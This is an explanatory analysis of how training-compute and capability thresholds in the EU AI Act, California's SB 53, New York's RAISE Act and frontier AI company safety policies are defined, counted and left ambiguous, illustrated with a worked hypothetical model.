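# Ambiguously Defined Quantities in Frontier AI Safety Thresholds and Commitments

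## What a safety threshold is made of

In AI governance, a safety threshold is a point past which the developer of an AI model takes on extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities, guarding it against theft or reporting accidents to a government. The European Union, California and New York have set such thresholds in law. Companies have set them in their own policies since 2023, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The laws mostly use compute thresholds, which apply to a model if its training took more than a set amount of computation. The company policies mostly use capability thresholds, which describe something a model can do, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon.

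Legislators want these duties to fall only on developers of the few most capable models. California's legislators wrote in the findings of SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, that they meant to track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Ideally a rule would select models by how dangerous they are, but nobody can measure that from the model alone, since it also depends on who will use the model, for what, and how well the rest of society can defend itself.

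So rule-makers look for a stand-in. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that risk estimates and capability tests track danger more closely than computation does, but are hard to carry out and come late in a model's development. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts and calculate it easily, and an outsider, such as the company renting out the chips, can confirm the figure without learning trade secrets. They recommend compute as a first filter to decide which models regulators examine, and capability tests to decide which safeguards those models need. California's SB 53 includes similar preferences. The state's Department of Technology must advise every year on whether to update the law's definitions, and must consider how early a developer can know that the law covers it, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify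 it.

### The basic terms

Computation is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip for AI data centers, which can perform 312 trillion FLOP per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that speed, about 53,000 of these chips would need a week to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's law. Reaching the 10^26 in California's law in the same time would take ten times as many.

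Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with a model than without it. Suppose 2 in 20 novices complete a laboratory exercise with the internet alone, and 7 in 20 complete it with the internet and a new model. The uplift is 5 in 20. The baseline, which is the condition the tester compares against, is the internet alone. If the comparison group can also use last year's chatbot, and 5 in 20 now succeed, the uplift falls to 2 in 20 even though the new model hasn't changed.

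### The laws and the company policies

Six instruments matter most:

- Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.
- Under SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, and a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and comply with it.
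- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, closely follows California's law and likewise makes large developers publish a framework that explains their approach to thresholds for catastrophic risk, as the law firm Davis Polk summarizes it.
- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) pairs a handful of capabilities with protections, so that a model able to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons calls for filters on its output, controls on access and security against theft.
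- Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches a "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches a "Critical" capability needs them already during development.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework belongs to the same family, which Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, describes as naming in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without safeguards.

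SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it defines and assesses capability thresholds, but leaves the wording of those thresholds to the developer. The developer must then follow what it wrote, and it may not make materially false statements about whether it does, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Looser wording in a threshold will make a breach harder to show.

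It is less clear how far this applies to the best-known policies, because the companies partly separate their promises from their legal duties. OpenAI covers its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which notes that the Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds. Anthropic also deals with statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has distinguished between what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do and what it recommends for the whole industry, which it does not commit to do alone. The policies also change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework, whose second version dates from April 2025.

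### Six parts

Most US states forbid driving with 0.08 grams or more of alcohol per 100 milliliters of blood. A complete threshold is more than a single number. It has six parts, any of which a legislature could leave out: the quantity, what counts towards it, the baseline, the method of measurement, the decision rule when the evidence is uncertain, and the person or body that decides.

A law against driving "after too much to drink" would not specify what to measure. It could be the number of drinks, blood alcohol or unsteadiness when walking a line, and these measures would rank drivers differently. Compute thresholds use a clear quantity, since FLOPs can be counted, but capability thresholds are often less clear about what to measure. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for AI self-improvement when its effect equals giving every researcher at the company a "highly performant mid-career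 research engineer assistant", and that effect could be measured in hours saved, experiments run or the quality of the results.

A drunk-driving law could also set its limit in grams per 100 milliliters without specifying when the driver's level counts. Someone who drinks fast and leaves at once may be under the limit while driving and over it an hour later at the police station. A training compute threshold similarly needs to specify which computation to include. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model) along with the original run, while Heim and Koessler would leave it out.

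Uplift always needs a baseline. Blood alcohol doesn't, because it has a natural zero, but a ban on driving "noticeably worse than normal" would, because "normal" could mean the driver's usual standard or the average motorist's. For help with known biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's baseline is the set of tools available in 2021. For help with novel ones, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. GPT-4 had come out by then, so a new model has less to add under Anthropic's baseline than under OpenAI's.

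A threshold also depends on how the quantity is measured. Breath-testing devices estimate blood alcohol with a fixed conversion ratio that is more accurate for some people than for others, so a driver could be under the limit on a breath test but over it on a blood test. Heim and Koessler point out that there is no standard method for measuring training compute. They think the details matter little, because the compute behind the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that pace, a 40 percent disagreement between two methods equals about three months of growth. This is a fair point about the trend, but the choice of method could still determine whether a model near the threshold counts as over it.

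For capabilities, the choice of method can change the conclusion about whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum describes three common approaches. Testers can compare a new model's scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe. They can test for one skill that experts regard as the bottleneck to real harm, such as laboratory technique. Or they can have novices work through a simulated attack, some with the model and some without. A model could easily beat its predecessor on written biology questions and still be no help to a novice in the laboratory. Anthropic's policy states that the company cannot yet specify which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a line.

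A decision rule determines what happens when a measurement is too close to the threshold to show which side the true value is on. If a breathalyzer with a margin of error of 0.005 shows 0.081 and the limit is 0.08, some authorities subtract a margin and let the driver go. A stricter rule would stop anyone from driving unless the test showed they were under the limit. OpenAI faced a similar problem in 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On September 1, after more testing, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. Between those dates, OpenAI's obligations depended on whether "cannot rule out" was enough to count as meeting the threshold. Its framework gives no formula for such cases. It provides for "indicative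 thresholds", which are scores on automated tests that OpenAI sets beforehand, but the verdict also depends on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so no score is decisive by itself.

The last element of a threshold is who decides whether it has been crossed. In a drink-driving case, an officer takes the reading and a court can reject it, but the driver has no say. Under the company policies, the developers assess themselves. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination, and the latter also interprets the policy. Anthropic provides for outside reviewers in some circumstances, but they can only comment.

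Public authorities have a larger role under the laws. New York gives its Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In the EU, the Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026. It has also published guidelines on how it interprets the Act. These are not legally binding but will guide its enforcement, according to the Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

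### Three kinds of fault

People who complain that a threshold is "vague" may have any of three quite different faults in mind.

Sometimes the wording has two definite readings. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy contained a threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its changelog that a reader could take this to mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. The two can differ greatly, since doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress. In April the company rewrote the passage to specify the rate of improvement. Once someone notices this kind of ambiguity, the author can easily fix it by choosing one reading and stating it.

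Vague boundaries are harder to deal with, because people can agree on what a phrase like "significantly help" means and still disagree about where on the scale it starts to apply. A model that saves a weapon maker one afternoon in a year of work does not help significantly, and a model that plans every step and corrects every mistake does, but a dictionary can't settle the cases in between. OpenAI's "meaningful" assistance and "reasonably hardened" targets are vague in the same way, as is the offense of driving "under the influence". Drafters may leave a term vague on purpose because they do not yet know what evidence will matter. Anthropic defends its flexibility on roughly that ground, while conceding that developers may differ widely on what makes a good risk assessment. Politicians can be less patient with vagueness. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she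 objected in a memorandum that the bill as drafted imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine, and she had already secured the legislature's agreement to amend it.

A threshold can be exact and still be a poor measure of the danger. Two drivers with a blood alcohol level of 0.08% may differ in how safely they drive, and rewording the limit would not change that. Heim and Koessler, who favor compute thresholds, call training compute an "imperfect proxy for risk". Some models are harmless despite being trained with a lot of compute, and others are harmful even though they used little. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, and changes made after the main training run can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. The remedies are to change the number, add a second measure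 such as a capability test or a count of users, or accept some errors in exchange for a threshold that is easy to check.

Making a vague term precise can cause this last fault. If a company replaces "significantly help" with a score of 60 percent on a named test, everyone can see whether a model has crossed the threshold, but the threshold is only as good as the test. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers keep having to replace tests as models outgrow them. Anthropic had a small version of this problem in 2024. Its policy specified placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could work autonomously, and the company substituted tasks it considered better. It then acknowledged that, on one reading of the old text, it should have amended the policy first.

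## The EU's 10^25 line: which computation counts towards it

The EU's compute threshold is an exact number, but two competent engineers could put the same model on opposite sides of it if they disagreed about which computation to count. Besides the main training run, a company may use computation to test methods on small models, generate practice problems with an existing model, or train a very large model only so that a smaller one can learn from its answers.

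Under Article 51(2) of the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and a model that has them counts as posing systemic risk. Recital 111, an explanatory paragraph before the articles, partly clarifies "cumulative" by including the computation for anything a developer does before deployment to make the model more capable. Its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Pre-training is the main training run, in which the model learns from a huge collection of text or images. Synthetic data is training data that a model has produced.

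A model above the line is presumed to pose a systemic risk. The company can contest this by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the European Commission considers the argument. It can't claim an exemption because of its safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model below the line as a systemic risk. The count therefore mostly determines who has to notify the Commission and who has the burden of proof. This matters because a company that puts itself below the line sends no notification, so the Commission may never learn that the count was close.

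### What the Commission counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on July 18, 2025, give details on which computation counts and include an annex on how to count it.

An invented model makes the rules easier to follow. Let one unit be 10^24 FLOP, so that the line is at 10 units. The developer spends:

- 5 units on pre-training
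- 3 units on generating synthetic data, which it keeps private
- 1.5 units on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training favors whatever scored well
- 20 units on training a larger "teacher" model, whose outputs the new model learns from
- 2 units on experiments that fail
- 0.5 units on training a reward model, which scores the attempts during reinforcement learning

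The Commission gives "training compute" two meanings. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it means only the computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Here that would be the pre-training and reinforcement learning, or 6.5 units. For a model with systemic risk, and for determining whether a model has systemic risk, it means the wider cumulative count. The Commission also uses the narrow meaning to decide whether a model is general-purpose, with an indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP, and to decide when a firm that modifies an ordinary model becomes responsible for the modified version.

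As a general rule, the Commission wants developers to include in the cumulative count all computation that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. This includes the computation used to generate private synthetic data, even data the developer discarded. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the computation for all 100, because it needed all 100 to find the 10. The count also includes the training of any older model whose weights (parameters) went into the new one. A developer that averages the weights of two finished models, or starts training from an existing model's weights, therefore adds the compute used to train those earlier models.

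The annex also lists computation that a developer may leave out, though the Commission notes that this list may change. Model evaluations and red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, are exempt because they diagnose a model without improving it. Failed experiments and exploratory research are exempt because they help only through what people learn from them. Publicly available synthetic data is exempt because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. Developers may also leave out calculations repeated to save memory, as well as the training of teachers and reward models. The Commission gives no reason for exempting the training of teachers and reward models. With these exclusions, the invented model's cumulative count is 5 + 3 + 1.5 = 9.5 units, just under the line.

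In April 2025 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, published an earlier draft of the rule in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025). The draft proposed to count whatever fed directly into training, such as synthetic data, and to exclude activities before the main pre-training run, such as prototypes and small test runs. A synthetic dataset that a company generated a month before that run could have fit both descriptions. The final version counts computation if it contributed to the model's capabilities, regardless of when it took place.

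As worded, the exemption for public data would allow the developer of the invented model to lower the count from 9.5 units to 6.5 by publishing its synthetic dataset. The model would be just as capable, though people who want more open training data may welcome the incentive.

It is also debatable whether reusable data should count at all. In a study of compute thresholds for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*) would count generated data if it depends on the state of the model in training, and leave it out if a developer could reuse it for other models. Heim, who wrote the 2024 paper on compute thresholds with Koessler, is one of the study's four authors. Their clearest case for counting is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against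 itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to work out each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it, so counting only the learning would miss more than 99 percent of the computation. Those moves would have been of little use for training a different system. A set of practice problems, by contrast, can train many models, and adding all the computation used to generate it to each model's total would count the same work several times. If the invented model's synthetic data is reusable in this way, this approach would put the model at 6.5 units, well below the Commission's figure.

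These questions used to matter less because pre-training took nearly all of the computation. Erben and colleagues estimate that for Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in 2024, fine-tuning took about 1 percent as much computation as pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, they estimate that the share of training computation used after the main run was about 20 percent. They say they would not have expected such a shift a year earlier.

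### The teacher's 20 units

Training the teacher takes by far the most compute in the example, and exempting it keeps the student model under the line. Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, can give a small model much of a large model's ability. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) lists it among the techniques that let developers improve a model's capabilities with less training compute. Another is model expansion, or building a larger model out of a smaller one. The Commission's rules handle expansion fairly well, because the new model uses the old one's weights and its count includes the old one's compute. A student model gets abilities from its teacher but no weights, so the only teacher compute that can count towards its total is the compute used to generate the teacher's answers.

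There are good arguments for the exemption. A teacher model can have a hundred students, and if the teacher's 20 units of computation counted towards each student's total, even a tiny model for phones would be presumed to pose a systemic risk. A company that distills from someone else's model often doesn't know how much computation went into that model. If a dangerous teacher is on sale, its developer already has duties for it.

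That last argument fails if the developer never releases the teacher. At 20 units, the teacher in the example is itself at twice the line. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and this exclusion might cover a purely internal teacher. However, the Commission also treats a model as on the market if a company runs it only in-house but could not supply its customers without it. The developer could hardly sell the student without having run the teacher, so the teacher is arguably on the market too. The Commission's examples don't include this case.

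Another part of the guidelines makes the teacher's exemption less secure. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the large pre-training run as work on the same model, and it mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. A student that a company distills from its own teacher might therefore be another version of the teacher and share its status. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, takes roughly this view, stating that smaller variants of a large model still count as general-purpose models if the large one did.

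Yet the annex exempts the teacher's training "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". Perhaps the exemption concerns only the arithmetic, and the student's status depends on whether it is really the same model as its teacher, which would reconcile the two passages. But a company with a count of 9.5 and an unreleased teacher has an obvious reason to prefer the other reading, and could cite the annex's wording to support it.

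### Estimating the number

Nobody counts the operations one by one. The Commission lets developers choose their method and describes two common ones. The hardware-based formula is

C = N · L · H · U

where C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the number of operations each chip could perform per second at its theoretical peak, and U the share of that peak it achieved. One of the Commission's examples is an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours, or 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds. With a peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second and a utilization of 50 percent, the result is about 10^23 FLOP.

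The architecture-based formula works from the design of the model:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, happen when the model makes its prediction, and about four more happen when the training procedure works out how to adjust the parameter. By this formula, training a language model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

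This formula doesn't work for every model, because mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters to process each token, while dense models use all of them. The AI Office's draft accounted for this by having developers enter only the active parameters. In the final guidelines, P is the total number of parameters, but the Commission offers the formula only for large dense language models. Using it for a mixture-of-experts model that activates a tenth of its parameters would overstate the computation tenfold.

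The two methods should agree, and they nearly do for a small language model in the AI Office's draft, which came to 1.98 × 10^22 FLOP when estimated from its architecture and 2.1 × 10^22 when estimated from its hardware. But when Erben and colleagues compared the methods on 23 pairs of estimates, the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a wide spread. If one method gave 9.5 units for the invented model and the other gave 13.3, the developer could choose the one that kept it under the line. Erben and colleagues would require both estimates and take their geometric mean, the square root of their product. That would be 11.2 units here, so the developer would have to notify.

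The Commission accepts an estimate if the developer's best judgment is that it is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. It allows this margin because the estimate may be made before training has finished. The AI Office's draft was stricter in one respect, because it presumed approximations valid only if they changed the result by less than 5 percent. With a 30 percent margin, a model reported at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP could have used anywhere from 6.65 × 10^24 to 12.35 × 10^24. To be sure of staying under 10^25, a developer would have to report less than about 7.7 × 10^24, and a regulator could be sure that a model was over only if the reported figure was more than about 14.3 × 10^24.

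The guidelines contain no special rule for the range in between, so the decision mostly depends on the estimate. Developers should estimate the cumulative count before pre-training begins. If the estimate is above the line, they must notify the Commission within two weeks and give the number to two significant figures. If it is below, they should keep monitoring the count throughout the model's life. The invented model's developer would have nothing to report at 9.5 units, but a later update of 0.6 units would bring the total to 10.1 and require a notification. The Commission adds that a notification may be due early if a developer can foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to cross the line. With a margin of 30 percent around 9.5, a cautious lawyer might well advise the company to notify anyway.

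Developers must also count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Many chips perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, which are more precise. A company that switches from 16 bits to 8 can therefore reach the line in about half the time on the same chips. Although an 8-bit operation is arguably less work than a 16-bit one, weights for different precisions would be hard to agree on, and they would give developers another way to lower the count without performing fewer operations.

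### Firms that modify someone else's model

Most firms that work with general-purpose models fine-tune an existing one, for example for legal or medical use. The Commission considers such a firm to be the provider of a new model only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A firm that becomes a provider has to document its changes and the data it used. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the firm also takes on the duties for systemic risk. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission describes this as an exceptional case that will not apply to most fine-tuning.

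The limit is relative because the same change takes more computation on a larger model. By the formula C ≈ 6 · P · D, training on an extra billion tokens takes ten times as much computation if the model has ten times as many parameters. A fixed limit would cover light changes to large models but not heavy changes to small ones.

If the firm can't find out or estimate how much computation went into the original, its limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model. A firm that modifies the invented model can use about 2.2 units without becoming a provider if it knows that the original's training compute, in the narrow sense, was 6.5 units. If the original developer doesn't disclose that figure and the firm can't estimate it, the limit is about 0.03 units, some 65 times lower.

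In the AI Office's draft, the one-third test also applied to the original developer, whose large modifications could create a new model. In the final version, it applies only to other firms, as the law firm Orrick noted in *EU Commission* (2025). Any later work by the original developer counts as work on the same model, and the developer must keep adding the computation to the total, even for small updates.

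The guidelines have no such rule for small modifications by others. Suppose a firm fine-tunes the invented model three times, using 1 unit each time. Each round is below the limit of 2.2 units, but the total is above it. If "the modification" means everything the firm has done to the original, the firm becomes a provider in the third round. If each round is a separate modification of the version before it, the firm could keep adding rounds indefinitely without becoming a provider. The first reading fits the purpose of the rule better, since the Commission chose the limit because it expects that much computation to change a model significantly, and splitting the computation into rounds doesn't alter that. But this reading is much harder to apply if three different firms do one round each, because the third may not know what the others did. It can also be unclear who the modifier is. When a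 customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, the Commission would look at who controls the weights, which is usually the developer.

The final version also lacks a safeguard that was in the draft. Suppose a firm takes the invented model at 9.5 units and adds 2 units of fine-tuning, for a total of 11.5. Under the draft, the AI Office would have presumed the firm to be the provider of a systemic-risk model because the total was over the line, as long as the firm could be expected to know the original model's count. Under the final criterion, the firm isn't a provider, because 2 units is less than a third of 6.5. The original developer didn't do the extra training, so a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP could be on the market with nobody responsible for assessing its systemic risks. The Commission could still apply its broader test of whether the model has changed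 significantly, since one third is only an indication, or it could designate the model.

### Two rival rulebooks

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposed a way of counting in *Measuring Training Compute* (2024), and some of its rules reappear in the Commission's annex. The Forum also counts operations equally at every precision, because it considers the number of operations the main driver of capabilities. It leaves out calculations repeated only to save memory. When a developer combines several models and trains them further together, the Forum counts all the training behind the resulting model.

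The Forum also excludes discarded versions and branches of a model, because their information doesn't explicitly enter the final one. This is close to the Commission's exemption for failed experiments, but hard to reconcile with the Commission's treatment of discarded data. A company that generates 100 samples and keeps 10 has to count all 100. If it trains ten small models with different settings and keeps only the best settings, it can probably exclude all ten as research, although in both cases it made many attempts to find a good one. The Commission distinguishes the two cases because people learn from the experiments, while the model learns from the data. This distinction works when a researcher gets an idea from the results, but less well when a program picks the best settings automatically.

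The Forum's brief doesn't mention synthetic data, which is its largest gap. It doesn't mention teacher models either, though one of its rules would seem to exclude them: models that a developer has trained separately and never jointly remain separate models, each with its own count. The Forum's example is a chat model with a separate safety filter. The Forum also proposes that when several variants of one model exceed a threshold, the developer should report only the best one about every six months, because testing every variant would cost a lot and add little information. The Forum's members would have to do the counting and reporting, so they have an interest in keeping both small, but that is no reason to reject sensible rules, such as ignoring calculations that add nothing to a model.

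Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, worry more about loopholes. They propose seven principles for counting computation and development costs. The principles aim to reduce opportunities for strategic gaming, avoid discouraging responsible risk mitigation, and let different companies and jurisdictions apply the rules consistently.

Counting more of a project's compute makes the threshold harder to game, because a company has less to gain by moving work around. If training the teacher model is exempt, a company can move compute from the student to the teacher, and if generating synthetic data is exempt, it can use more compute on data and less on the main run. But some exemptions support risk mitigation. If safety tests counted, a company near the line could avoid the EU's obligations by testing less. The Commission avoids this by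 exempting evaluations and red-teaming.

In the latest version of their paper, Casper and colleagues compare the seven principles with the Forum's brief and the Commission's draft rules. They describe the Commission as counting teacher models, but the final annex exempts the training of those models. On this point, the Commission's count is now narrower than the comparison suggests.

The table applies the approaches to the invented model. The last column counts all the computation in the project, which is what the argument against gaming implies if taken to its logical conclusion.

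| Units of 10^24 FLOP | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Private synthetic data | 3 | 0 or 3 | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Teacher training | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Failed experiments | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Reward model | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 9.5 | 6.5 or 9.5 | 32 |

The Commission's count and the whole-project count differ by a factor of about 3.4. Heim and Koessler worried little about differences in method because computation was growing fourfold a year, but even at that rate this gap equals more than ten months of growth. It is also far larger than the 30 percent error margin.

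A count of 32 isn't necessarily a better measure of danger. Two companies could build identical models, one after a year of failed experiments and the other at the first attempt, and only a whole-project count would treat the first company's model as larger. Failed experiments reflect a company's budget more than its model. Teacher training is different because what the teacher learned does reach the student, though nobody has a good way to measure how much. Counting all 20 units towards the student is probably too much if the teacher has many students, but counting none is surely too little. If even a tenth of the teacher's training counted, the invented model would total 11.5 units, which is over the line.

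### Since August 2026

For a year after the rules took effect, the Commission could not fine providers for a wrong count. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order measures up to a recall from the market, and fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* still refers developers to the July 2025 guidelines, where the threshold is 10^25. The Commission can revise the guidelines when it sees a need. It can also change the threshold itself through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation, and according to its FAQ it must do so when technological developments require it.

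To enforce the line, the Commission needs a way to check developers' counts, and Erben and colleagues suggest several. Regulators could compare a developer's hardware estimate with its architecture estimate and investigate any large discrepancy. They could also look for models that perform unusually well for the computation their developers report. Cloud companies could supply records of how many chips a customer used and for how long, although it isn't clear that the AI Act gives regulators access to them. Protecting whistleblowers would help with training runs that a company doesn't declare. These checks would work better on the main run than on the disputed items. For example, a cloud company can see that a customer's chips were busy, but not whether they were producing data for the new model or running an experiment that failed.

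The Joint Research Centre published this study in October 2025 in a collection of six by outside experts, meant to help implement the AI Act. The collection doesn't represent the Commission's position. Other studies cover recognizing high-impact capabilities, safety benchmarks and how widely a model is used. One proposes using changes in a modified model's behavior to judge whether it is a new model. That would avoid the question of whether small modifications add up, since a tester would only need to compare the modified model with the original.

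Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They think the present threshold catches too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that a regulator with limited staff should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. They acknowledge that better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. The case for raising it depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to catch every model with a certain ability has to fall over time, while one meant to pick out the current leaders has to rise with them. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models, and the Commission doesn't take it to mean a fixed level, so the law fits the purpose of picking out the leaders better.

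If the line were 10^26, the hypothetical model would be under it even if its developer counted all 32 units. The same disputes would then arise over models about ten times as large. Their developers would have more to gain from a favorable count, because fewer of their competitors would have any duties.

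## The 10^26 line in American laws and bills

California, New York and several bills in Congress already use the threshold that Erben and colleagues recommend for Europe, 10^26 operations. The American texts contain much less guidance on how to count those operations than the European Commission gave developers in its annex of counting rules. California's definition of a frontier model, for example, is two sentences long.

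### Where the number came from

President Biden introduced the 10^26 threshold in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which made developers report to the federal government on models trained with more than that many operations. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the order also made cloud companies report computing clusters that exceeded 10^20 operations per second and had networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

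California's first attempt at a state law, SB 1047, used the cost of training as a threshold. According to the blogger thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, the bill applied to companies that trained a model with at least $100 million of compute, fine-tuned such a model with at least $10 million of their own additional compute, or rented out very large clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York's legislators also used a dollar threshold at first. The RAISE Act they passed in 2025 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

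A cost test needs its own counting rules, because the cost of a training run depends on the price of chips. Suppose a developer rents A100 chips at $2 an hour and runs them at half their peak speed. Performing 10^26 operations would then take about 178 million chip-hours and cost about $356 million. If newer chips cut the price of an operation by three quarters, the same run would cost $89 million, and a law that required both 10^26 operations and $100 million would no longer cover it. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act use the developer's revenue instead of the cost of training.

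### What the definition counts

AGORA's copy of SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model is a general model trained on broad data and suited to a wide range of tasks. The count must include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model.

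Operations on integers (whole numbers) also count, so a developer can't get under the line by switching number formats. The law has no rule on precision, so an operation on 4-bit numbers presumably counts as much as one on 16-bit numbers.

The word "other" is less clear. It makes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning examples of material modifications, so a developer could argue that a light round of fine-tuning isn't material and needn't count. But the legislature named fine-tuning and put "any" before it, which suggests that "material" limits only the modifications it didn't name.

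The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, teacher models, reward models or failed experiments. In statutes, "shall include" often introduces an incomplete list, so California could argue that generating private synthetic data is part of the original training run. If every item for the invented model in the previous section were ten times as large, its pre-training and reinforcement learning would total 6.5 × 10^25 operations. Including synthetic data would raise the count to 9.5 × 10^25, just under the 10^26 threshold. Including the teacher's 2 × 10^26 would take it far over.

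A developer with an unreleased teacher is more likely to be covered by the law in California than in Europe. The teacher is itself a frontier model, and SB 53 applies to a developer as soon as it starts training one, whether or not it plans a release. A large developer must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The public learns less, because a developer has to publish a transparency report only when it deploys a frontier model. If the company never deploys the teacher and the student isn't a frontier model, it can sell the student without publishing a report.

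The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025, the New York State Senate's *S. 6953-B*, defined "knowledge distillation" as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. The final act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, omits the term. Governor Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The act repeats California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

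Neither California's definition nor New York's prescribes an estimation method or a margin of error. Given the average gap that Erben and colleagues found between the two common methods, a developer could get 9 × 10^25 with one and 1.26 × 10^26 with the other. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would help a company that published something inaccurate, but it wouldn't obviously help one that published nothing because it believed it was under the line.

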